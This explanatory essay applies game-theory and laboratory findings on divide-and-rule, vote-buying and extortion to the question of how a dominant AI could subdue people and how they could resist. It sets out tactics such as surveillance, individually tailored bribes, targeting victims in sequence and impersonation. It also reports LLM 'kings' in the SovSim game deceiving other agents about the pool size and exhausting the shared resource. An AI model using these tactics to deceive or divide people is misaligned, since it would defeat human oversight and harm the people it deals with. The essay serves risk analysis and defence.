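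Segal and Whinston showed in 2000 that the monopoly need not rely on these expectations if it can make different offers to different customers. Suppose that each customer loses 10 if the rival stays away and the monopoly gains 9 per customer. Paying all 100 customers for their losses would cost 1,000 and bring in only 900. Paying only 86 of them, which is enough to keep the rival out, costs 860 and leaves a profit of 40, while the other 14 lose 10 each and receive nothing. The monopoly can pay even less by approaching customers one at a time. Each knows that if she refuses, the monopoly can still afford to buy enough signatures from the others, so she signs for almost nothing. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested such contracts in the laboratory and found that different offers made exclusion more likely when buyers could communicate.

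In a reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. One is that a firm must reach a minimum size to operate. Some alternatives to a dominant AI might meet this condition. A payment network run by people, for example, needs enough users to cover its costs. An AI could offer discounts to some users until the network closed. Everyone would then depend on the AI, including people who had never accepted a discount.

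Rulers can combine payments with punishment. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models rulers who enrich themselves at their subjects' expense in countries with weak institutions. Subjects have to cooperate to depose such a ruler. He can prevent them from cooperating by imposing punitive taxes on anyone who proposes deposing him and giving the proceeds to those whose support the proposer needs.

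Suppose two groups each earn 10 and the ruler takes 5 from each. If they depose him, each keeps 10. When one group proposes this, the ruler takes all of its income, stops taxing the other group, and gives it an extra 1. The other group now has 11 and prefers to keep the ruler. Since each group can foresee this, neither makes the proposal, and the ruler goes on taking 5 from each without paying the extra 1. Over a longer period he would have to offer more, because the groups would gain every year from having removed him. The strategy therefore works best on short-sighted groups, and for rulers with other money to spend, such as foreign aid or income from natural resources. An AI with large earnings of its own would be in a similar position.

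### Making division harder

Secret ballots make bribery more expensive because the briber cannot tell whose vote was decisive. Dal Bó calculates that if the developer sees only whether the sale went through, the developer must offer two of the three neighbours full compensation, which costs about 20 instead of almost nothing. With 101 voters, the cost would be about 510. This is only about half of what the voters would lose, so secrecy does not stop someone rich enough to pay.

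She also has to spend about 20 if she can see the votes but can only offer a fixed payment for each yes vote, because each offer must be attractive however the others vote. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds that a buyer can do better by bribing more members than the measure needs to pass. Each member's vote is then less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller bribe, even if the bribed members coordinate on the outcome they like best.

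People who answer to others may need publicity more than secrecy. A legislator who would lose office for a corrupt vote loses it even if the vote doesn't change the outcome, so a briber has to compensate for that loss. Open voting also lets constituents identify and replace the legislators who took bribes. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless constituent pressure is strong and well informed. By this reasoning, ordinary people should be able to resist an AI anonymously, while officials who negotiate with it should do so openly.

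Binding mutual promises address the problem more directly. Before the developer makes any offers, the neighbours could agree that anyone who votes yes must pay a large sum to those who vote no. She would then also have to cover these penalties, which the neighbours could set as high as they liked. But they would need enough money to pay them and a way to enforce the agreement. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can serve this purpose for legislators. Countries facing an AI could deposit money they would forfeit if they made a separate deal with it, as long as the AI could not reach the account.

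The group can also change how many people the briber needs. If the sale required all three votes, every neighbour would be decisive and the developer would have to compensate them all in full. Similarly, an AI that any one of five countries could shut down would have to satisfy all five. But each country could then shut down a useful system for selfish reasons, and Dal Bó notes that giving every member a veto would make most real committees ineffective.

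Publicity about the attacker's aims can work against sequential attack. In the model by Che and colleagues, a credible message that the attacker values A and B about equally can lead B to help A when she would otherwise have stayed out. Evidence about what an AI was trying to obtain could do the same, especially if it came from a source all the possible victims trusted. But if the evidence showed that the AI had a special reason to attack A, publishing it would make B less likely to help.

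### What an AI could do more easily

None of these models is about AI, so what follows is inference. An agent that could watch and address millions of people individually would find four steps easier than a human ruler does.

- Seeing who acted. Bribes for decisive votes require the briber to know how each person voted. Dal Bó points out that a spy can defeat a secret ballot, and an AI with access to phones and cameras might be such a spy everywhere.
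- Making individual offers. At one cent each, small payments to eight billion people would cost 80 million dollars. Software could also work out and deliver a different offer to each person, which would take a human briber an enormous staff.
- Telling each group why it is safe. An AI could give every group its own explanation of why the attack on its neighbour was a special case. This would be risky if the groups compared what they had heard.
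- Choosing the order of attack. An agent that could predict people's reactions could begin with a victim whom few others identify with, or one against whom it had a well-known grievance.

Contacting people individually would not make every scheme easier for an AI. Dal Bó describes bribes that depend on the share of votes cast for each side, which could rig even a secret election cheaply. They work only if voters know what the others have been offered, and he thought a briber would probably have to advertise them in the mass media. An AI could send such offers privately to everyone, but people would not learn from private messages alone what their neighbours had been offered. They would learn it from a public announcement, but that would also show everyone that the AI was trying to bribe them all.

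## Laboratory experiments with people facing a dominant player

The models of division mostly assume that people care only about their own gain. Economists have tested this assumption by paying volunteers to play games based on these models. The volunteers resist more often than the models predict, though usually not often enough to stop a dominant player.

### A leader and two responders

Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have spent years running a laboratory version of Weingast's game in which the ruler can favour one group over the other. The game has one leader and two responders. If the leader takes nothing, he earns 6 and each responder earns 8. He may take from both responders or from only one. As in the simpler game, each victim of a successful taking loses 6, of which the leader gains 3. Challenging him costs a responder 1, and only a joint challenge defeats him. If he takes from only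 one responder, he gives 1 of his gain to the other, the beneficiary. A joint challenge leaves him with 0 and each responder with 7.

If the leader takes from A and favours B, the responders face these results:

| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A 7, B 7 | A 1, B 9 |
| A acquiesces | A 2, B 8 | A 2, B 9 |

B earns more by acquiescing, whatever A does. A can foresee this, so A acquiesces too and the leader ends with 8. If everyone cared only about money, talking would not help, because B would have no reason to keep a promise to challenge.

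But the leader cannot be sure that B is that selfish. Dividing the responders earns him 8 if it works and 0 if it fails, while leaving both alone earns him 6 for certain. In a single round, dividing them therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of a joint challenge is below one in four.

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that leaders left both responders alone in only 7% of cases when the responders could not communicate. This rose to between 25% and 37% when responders could tell each other whether they intended to challenge, depending on whether they did so before or after the leader's decision. The messages were not binding, so the increase suggests that some beneficiaries were willing to lose money to stop a leader from taking from the other responder. Rigdon and Smith (2010) replicated the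 finding that communication makes leaders take less often, and the results of their additional treatments also suggested motives other than money.

Responders sent different messages when the leader could read them, and leaders used what they read to decide whom to rob. Private communication can help people resist, but an AI that monitored their conversations could use them to choose its targets in the same way.

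### Repeated play helps the leader too

Weingast expected repetition to protect responders, since each could refuse to help anyone who had failed to help before. Cason and Mui tested this in 2012 with students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. The data cover 522 people, 144 of them from the 2007 experiment. Some met new partners in every round. Others stayed in the same group of three for 50 rounds, for 8 rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of the treatments, each responder could send one private message after the leader's decision to say whether they intended to challenge.

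The table gives average rates after the first 20 rounds. A joint challenge rate is the share of divisions that both responders challenged.

| Length of time together | Leader took: no messages | Leader took: messages | Joint challenge: no messages | Joint challenge: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
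| Random, 8 rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Without messages, only groups that stayed together for 50 rounds showed a clear reduction in taking from repetition, and their leaders still took in two-thirds of rounds. Messages between people who met for a single round worked about as well as 50 rounds together without messages. In every treatment without messages, the rate of joint challenge stayed well below one in four, so a leader who kept dividing the others usually profited.

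Leaders soon learned not to rob both responders at once. In the first ten rounds, both responders challenged 69% of such attempts. At that rate, a leader who earns 12 from a successful attempt and 0 from a failed one would average only 3.7. After those rounds, more than 95% of takings targeted only one responder.

The averages conceal large differences between sessions with the same rules. In one 50-round session with messages, leaders took from other players in 10% of rounds, and in another they did so in 94%. Weingast's theory would lead us to expect such differences, because the same game can settle into either respect for rights or routine abuse.

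Repetition also lets a leader retaliate. A beneficiary who challenges gives up only 1 or 2 in that round, but the leader can make her the victim in the next one. If the other responder does not help her, she earns 2 in each later round instead of 9. Even someone who hates seeing others robbed may hesitate to take that risk for a stranger.

Leaders often did retaliate against beneficiaries who challenged them. Cason and Mui looked at the eight-round games in which the leader took from responders in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary challenged the leader in the first round, and the leader retaliated against her in eight. When both responders challenged in the first round, the leader retaliated against the beneficiary in 10 of 13 games.

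But challenges by beneficiaries were also common in the games that ended well. In 30 eight-round games, the leader tried to divide the responders but took from them in at most half of the rounds and left both alone in the last. A beneficiary had challenged him in 26 of these games. Both sets of figures come from games selected by how they ended, so they don't show how likely a beneficiary's challenge was to succeed.

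A further treatment tested whether fear of retaliation kept beneficiaries from challenging the leader. The computer relabelled the responders at random in every round, so the leader could not tell which ones had challenged him before. Beneficiaries then challenged 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint challenges rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, almost exactly the level at which dividing the responders stops being profitable for the leader in a single round. Anonymity, a protection against bribes in Dal Bó's model, therefore also protects people against punishment. An AI that could identify individuals from their phones or writing style would remove this protection.

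Joint challenges became rarer as a game went on. In games of random length with messages, responders jointly challenged 33% of divisions in the first three rounds and 16% in later rounds. Part of the decline occurred because groups that defeated the leader early had fewer divisions left to challenge. The rest fits the model by Angeletos and colleagues, in which a failed attack discourages later ones.

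### Whose promises matter

In the 2012 study, the beneficiary's message had much more influence than the victim's. Adding up the four treatments with messages gives these rates:

| Who said they would challenge | Divisions | Joint challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Victims said they would challenge in 73% of cases, and beneficiaries said so in only 32%. The beneficiary learns little from a victim's promise, because almost anyone who has just been robbed would like help. A beneficiary's promise is more informative because she would gain nothing by making it if she cared only about money, so it suggests that she is one of the people who want the leader to fail. Victims could use these promises to challenge when they had a partner and save their money when they did not. The share of divisions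 that only one responder challenged fell from 28–42% without messages to 22–29% with them.

For resistance to an AI, this suggests listening to people who profit from it. A public commitment from its largest customers could do more to persuade others to act than a statement by workers whose jobs it has destroyed, because everyone would expect the workers to oppose it. In the laboratory, however, each message came from its apparent sender. An AI that could imitate people convincingly might send false promises until nobody trusted the real ones.

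Free conversation worked much better than a choice between two fixed messages. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui found that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when responders could write whatever they liked. At that rate, a leader who divides earns an average of 3.4, less than the 6 he would get by leaving both responders alone. The improvement came mainly from the freedom to write, and less from having several chances to state intentions. Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser, who studied free-form messages in other coordination experiments, suggest that such messages also convey how strongly the sender wants the other person to follow.

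Governments and companies, which might have to lead resistance to an AI, make decisions collectively. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced every individual player with a group. Groups resisted and divided at the same rates as individuals had, and communication again helped deter the leaders. This is some reason to think the results apply to small committees, but a government also has voters, factions and laws, which a group of students does not.

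Buying people off can also cost more in practice than in theory. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2014), in *Naked Exclusion in the Lab*, tested the exclusive contracts that a monopoly can use to keep out a rival. Monopolies that approached buyers one at a time were better at keeping the rival out than those that approached them all at once. But they paid the buyers substantial amounts, although in theory each buyer should sign for almost nothing. Buyers who refuse small payments make it more expensive to divide a group, though the expense may not matter to an AI with a very large income.

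### Bosses and kings

The leader in Cason and Mui's game takes what people already have. A dominant player can also discourage people from producing anything it could take. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied this effect in groups of four.

Each person starts with $10 and decides how much of it to put into a shared fund. Every dollar contributed becomes $3, and the four share the fund equally, so a contributor gets back 75 cents of each dollar and the other three get 75 cents each. If nobody contributes, the group ends with $40. If everyone contributes everything, it ends with $120. The experiment compared three versions:

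- In the equal version, all four people decide at the same time.
- In the boss version, one person decides last, after seeing what the others have contributed, but has the same choices as they had.
- In the king version, one person decides last and can also take any amount from the fund, including all of it.

The experimenters ran the same three versions with a common pool. The pool starts with $120, and each person can take up to $30. Every $3 that someone takes is worth $1 to that person, and all four share what remains. The king again decides last, but he can take everything the others have left. The possible payoffs match those of the shared fund, so people who cared only about the final amounts would act the same way in both.

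The study had 280 participants in 70 groups, 38 of them with a king. Each group played once, anonymously. In both settings, groups earned less on average with a boss than among equals, and less still with a king. The effect of a king was statistically clear in both settings, but the effect of a boss was barely clear for the shared fund and not clear in the other setting. With a king present, the other three also contributed less, or took more for themselves, than people in the equal version. They had no way to punish the king, so their only defence was to cooperate less, which hurt them too.

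Kings took much more from the common pool than from the shared fund. With the shared fund, the other players' contributions added an average of $15.84 each, and kings removed an average of only 63 cents, net of the contributions some of them made. With the common pool, the others each left an average of $13.41 of their $30 allowances. The king could then take about $70, including the $30 he could have taken in the other versions, and he took about $48. (The paper's figure of $18.16 counts only the amount above $30.) By these averages, the king's $48 was worth $16 to him, and the group ended with about $55 of a possible $120.

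Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. The others gave the money in the shared fund, so a king may feel that he owes them something. The money in the common pool was there from the start, so he sees every dollar the others take as a loss. On this account, the dominant player's restraint depends on a human sense of what counts as a gift, and people could not rely on an AI to show the same restraint unless it shared that sense.

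The kings in the common-pool game were more generous than self-interest required. A king who cared only about his own payoff would have taken everything, because he earned $1 from each $3 he took but only 75 cents from each $3 he left. A purely selfish dominant agent may therefore cause larger losses than the human kings did.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can also dominate another without any special position in the game. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, showed how in a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 5.

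Press and Dyson found that one player can fix the relationship between the two average payoffs, whatever the other does. With an extortion factor of 3, the relationship is

extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

The extorter therefore gains three times as much as the opponent, compared with the 1 that each would earn if they never cooperated. A simple program can enforce this by remembering only the previous round. It cooperates with these probabilities:

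- 11/13 if both players cooperated.
- 1/2 if only the program cooperated.
- 7/26 if only the opponent cooperated.
- 0 if neither cooperated.

Against someone who always cooperates, the program ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. Both players earn 3 in those rounds. In the other four, the program earns 5 and the opponent earns 0, so the program averages 41/11, or 3.73, per round and the opponent averages 21/11, or 1.91.

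The opponent can cooperate less, but loses money by doing so. The table shows the averages for an opponent who decides at random in each round:

| Share of rounds in which the opponent cooperates | Opponent earns | Extorter earns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Two-thirds | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Half | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who keeps adjusting their behaviour to earn more will drift towards full cooperation, which is also best for the extorter, but someone who understands the strategy may refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The opponent loses relatively little by refusing, because the extorter loses three units for every unit the opponent gives up. If the opponent cooperates in fewer than two-thirds of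 the rounds, the extorter earns less than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with extorting programs and with generous programs, which accept a larger share of any loss when cooperation breaks down. The extorting programs finished ahead of every person they played. But people cooperated less with them, even though this reduced their own earnings, so the extorting programs earned less than the generous ones. The volunteers punished unfairness even though the programs followed fixed rules and could not learn from the punishment.

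Later experiments suggest that this resistance depends on the circumstances. Zhijian Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. This is discouraging because people might deal with the same AI system for years and know that it is a machine. They may feel less need to punish a machine for being unfair, or learn that punishing it does not benefit them.

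Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, studied people playing against one another. When the player who finished ahead received a bonus, extorters refused to moderate their behaviour and their partners had to give in. Without the bonus, players used generous strategies. An AI that valued being ahead of people, and not only its own gains, might likewise keep extorting them after it had stopped being profitable.

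These games have only two players, so a person who refuses knows that doing so will lower the extorter's payoff. Suppose that an AI used the program with a factor of 3 on millions of people separately, and that each person either cooperated fully or refused completely. It would earn 3.73 per round from each person who gave in and 1 from each who refused. If more than about 27% refused, its average would fall below the 3 it could get by cooperating fairly with everyone. Each refuser would give up 0.91 per round, but one person's refusal would hardly affect the AI, so free riding would again be a problem. The calculation assumes that the AI has something to gain from human cooperation.

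### How far the results carry over to an AI

The experiments involve very few people. In Cason and Mui's game, two responders have to agree, and with free conversation they did so 58% of the time. If ten people all had to join, and each decided independently and was as likely to join as the average responder, they would succeed only about 7% of the time. Real groups can do better because their members do not decide independently. They can hold meetings, elect leaders and punish those who stay out, which the participants could not do.

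The stakes were also small. Participants at Purdue typically earned between $25 and $40 for about 50 rounds, or less than a dollar a round. This could make resistance look either stronger or weaker than it would be with more at stake. People who give up a few cents to punish a greedy stranger may not risk prison, but they might also fight harder for their freedom than for a few cents.

The most important difference from a vastly more capable AI agent is that the leaders and kings were stronger only because the rules gave them more options. They were students like the people they faced, and they had no special ability to predict what others would do or to deceive them. The responders saw immediately whenever something was taken, and a joint challenge always worked. The extorting programs were not especially intelligent either, and had an advantage because they kept to a fixed rule while people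 adapted to it.

A more capable agent could also choose its demands more carefully. With an extortion factor of 1.5, a person who always cooperates earns 2.54 and the extorter earns 3.31. Many people who would refuse 1.91 might accept 2.54, which is not far below the 3 they would get under fair cooperation. An AI that could estimate the lowest payoff each person would accept could leave them with slightly more than that. None of the volunteers in these experiments faced such an opponent.

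## Experiments with AI systems as the stronger party

Researchers have begun to give AI systems the dominant role in experiments. Most use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and reply in words.

### Kings that rule over their own copies

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the common-pool game of Cox and colleagues for AI agents, under the name SovSim. As in the human version, four players share $120, and each earns $1 for every $3 it takes plus a quarter of what is left. But SovSim lasts up to 12 rounds. After each round the remainder doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. The group can therefore take $60 a round, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool.

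Three versions come from the human experiment: equals, a boss who chooses last but has the same $30 limit as the others, and a king who chooses last and can take everything. Borah adds a misreporting king, who also tells the others the size of the pool before they choose. The figure can be false, and the others do not see the true one.

In each game the same model plays all four agents, with different instructions for each role. Borah tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and ran each version five times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

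| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
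| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Out of 55 runs of each version, 52 runs among equals lasted to the end, compared with 36 with a boss, 15 with a king and 7 with a king who could misreport. When Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, the results hardly changed.

Greed alone does not explain the collapses, because even a selfish king should hold back if it looks ahead. If the other three agents take $15 each in every round, $75 is left. A king that also takes $15 each round until the last, when it takes everything left, earns 11 × 20 + 25 = $245 over the game. A king that takes all $75 in the first round earns $25 and then nothing. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's king found $78 in the pool and took $72, which ended the game. It had calculated its earnings for that round correctly but had not considered the next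 one. In a separate test, however, the same model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions.

The weaker agents also helped deplete the pool. In one run, all three of o3's peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each took the maximum of $30. GPT-5's peasants often did the same, and its games under a king lasted about four rounds on average. Emptying the pool is the only leverage the three peasants have, and it could work as a threat if they agreed to do it whenever the king took more than $15. But the agents could not talk to one another or to the king, so they emptied the pool out of fear and lost it for themselves too.

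Across the eleven models, games ended sooner where the leader took a larger share of what the others had left. The correlation is −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a leader that takes everything ends the game at once.

GPT-4o, playing the king, took about $15 to $20 in most rounds and about $75 in the last. In every GPT-4o run that Borah examined, its written reasoning for the last round was that the pool no longer needed to regrow. An AI that treated people well because it needed their work might likewise stop treating them well once it no longer needed that work.

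Across six models, kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. They had been told they could announce any figure, so this shows that they would deceive when allowed to, but gives little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted. Misreporting gave these kings a larger share but did not shorten the games by a statistically clear amount. Games with Gemini-3.1-Flash, which was not among the six, lasted all 12 rounds without misreporting and three with it.

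SovSim has no version in which agents can communicate, punish or form coalitions. Its closest equivalent to an institution is the boss's $30 limit. Games with the same six models lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with this limit, compared with 4.5 under a king. The limit worked without changing the leader's goals, but software enforced it, whereas people would have to enforce a limit on a real AI themselves. The pool's survival also doesn't show that the workers were treated fairly. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, and its workers sustained the pool by taking only about $9 each.

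Borah reports that GPT-4o's king, which took $17.40 in the first round, came closest to the human kings, but this comparison leaves out the first $30 that the human kings took. When everything is counted, human kings took roughly 70% of what they found, GPT-4o and o3 about a fifth, and GPT-4o-mini 96%. However, the human kings played only one round, so they had no future earnings to protect.

The king in SovSim has more power than the other characters but is no more intelligent, because the same model plays every role. Using one model may also make the peasants behave more alike than people would, so if one panics, the rest may too. Five runs per version are too few to measure moderate differences for a single model. No humans play, so the results show how these models use power over copies of themselves, which may differ from how they would use it over people.

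Other work suggests that giving AI agents the means to punish would not be enough to ensure cooperation. Borah cites a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish free riders. Models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to opt out of punishing and to free ride. People who hoped to use AI agents as allies against a dominant one would face the same collective action problem among those allies.

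### Changing people's minds

If an AI can persuade enough people not to act, it does not need to defeat them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

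The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared each result with a control group that had chatted about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, the AI systems moved people by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
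| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI systems in their own experiment. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

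Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A speed limit could therefore make an AI no more persuasive than an expert in a single conversation, but the AI could still hold millions of conversations at once.

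Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Members of a group might catch such errors by comparing what they had heard, but these experiments could not test this because every conversation involved only two people.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. Donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than crossing a picket line or abandoning an uprising.

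The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. In the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. An AI trying to keep people passive for years would probably have to keep talking to them, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

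A brief effect could be enough to stop one strike or vote. Suppose an action needs half the population and 55% intend to join. If an AI talks one in ten of those people out of it, only 49.5% are left and the action fails. Dissuading people is easier when the AI can reach them privately just before they act. It may be harder when they also hear from friends and colleagues, since the human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to the people they addressed.

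Organisers could also use AI to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that low-cost AI persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. They also point out that suppliers can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. Organisers who relied on the dominant AI itself, or on a company allied with it, could lose that help when they most needed it.

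### Helping people agree

Language models can also help groups find common ground. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind published a trial of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
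2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes.
4. Members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to write a revised version.

Groups in the trial were less divided afterwards than before. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds and the mediators took minutes. Speed matters when responding to a fast-moving agent. Tessler and colleagues praise a 20-year American public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys, whereas a round with the Habermas Machine took about 15 minutes per question.

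Later work has found obstacles to using such systems with whole populations. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The people most worried about a dominant AI might therefore be the least likely to take part in deliberations run by one.

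AI systems can also join a discussion as members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents had to agree on descriptions of abstract figures. The share of agents in each group ranged from zero to three-quarters. Only 6 of the 127 human participants were in the condition with the most agents, so the experiment offers little evidence about groups where agents heavily outnumber people.

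People can all like a statement without committing to act on it. In Cason and Mui's experiments, promises were most useful when they came from people who had something to lose by keeping them, and a text written by a machine may not convey that information. Agreement would help most with the problem Hadfield and Weingast describe, in which people are willing to resist but disagree about what counts as a violation. A mediator could look for a rule that people in many countries accept, and publishing the rule along with the level of support for it could make it common knowledge.

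The group would have to trust whoever ran the mediator. Tessler and colleagues note that changing the method of combining rankings can give a minority more weight. In the 2024 trial, the revised statements gave minority views more than their share. If a dominant AI controlled the system, it could choose the draft that restricted it least from 32 acceptable ones.

### Superintelligence trained in isolation

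How developers train an AI system may affect how it treats people once it is far more capable than they are. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods of developing AI are likely to produce an uncooperative superintelligence. It calls these methods solipsistic, after the view that only one's own mind exists, because the training data, the measure of success used to adjust the model and the tests used to score it all stay the same whatever the model does.

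The standard mathematical description of such training assumes that an action a in situation s leads to a new situation s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), whatever strategy the agent follows. After release, people see the agent's strategy, π, and adapt to it, so the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). For example, a booking agent might learn that reserving several tables under false names secures a good one. If restaurants react by overbooking, the same trick can leave the agent's user without a table.

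Trivedi and colleagues conclude that exploiting others tends to defeat itself, because it gives them a reason to change the behaviour being exploited. They don't think better prediction would solve this, because a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent and people react to being predicted. Even a correct prediction would not give an agent the right to decide for everyone, since people in open societies expect to be able to challenge important decisions. The researchers use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society chooses among its available stable arrangements, so an agent can cooperate only by taking part in that process.

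SovSim gives mixed evidence on whether the kind of training that Trivedi and colleagues criticise makes a model uncooperative. Its models were trained in broadly that way, yet games among equals nearly always lasted to the end. The models may have learned to cooperate from human writing, which contains a great deal about cooperation. Most of the cooperation disappeared when one agent became king, which fits the argument better. But GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved the pool even then, so the general method of training does not determine the outcome. A direct test would compare models trained with and without partners who respond to them.

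Whether exploitation defeats itself depends on what people can do in response. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke stronger reactions because they give people more reason to react. But having more reason to resist does not make people better able to resist, and an AI that needed nothing from them would lose nothing if they withdrew their cooperation. The point about legitimacy is limited in the same way, since an agent that does not need people's consent can act without their approval.

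An agent also does not always need to predict people to control them. The bribes in Dal Bó's example work regardless of what the neighbours expect one another to do.

Some safety researchers would prefer one well-aligned system to many interacting ones, which could collude or deadlock. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a single system would still have to deal with people and other algorithms after its release, and that nothing would correct it if its alignment were slightly wrong. They recommend testing AI against partners who adapt, and designing institutions that make cooperation worthwhile for it.

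However, contact with other agents does not guarantee cooperation with people. Trivedi and colleagues themselves cite pricing programs that learned through competition with one another to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Such training could teach an AI to work well with other AI systems against the people they deal with.

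## Cases where weaker parties held or steered a stronger system

The laboratory volunteers had little time to prepare and few people to consult. Weaker parties that could organise or study their opponent beforehand have sometimes done much better. An internet crowd has drawn with the world's best chess player, and programs that play Go badly have beaten superhuman ones. In tests, small groups of users have changed what a music service recommends.

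### Crowds against a chess champion

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against a crowd that anyone could join. He won in 62 moves over four months. In 2025 the world number one, Magnus Carlsen, played a similar game on Chess.com, and the crowd drew with him after six and a half weeks.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
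| Players over the whole game | About 50,000 | About 143,000 |
| Votes on a typical move | About 5,000 | About 16,000 |
| Voting rule | Most votes wins | Most votes wins |
| Time | One move a day | 24 hours for each side's move |
| Official advisers | Four young players, mostly working apart | Five coaches, who joined the discussion |
| Chess programs | Both sides used them | The site's general rules forbid them |
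| Starting position | Normal | Back row in random order |

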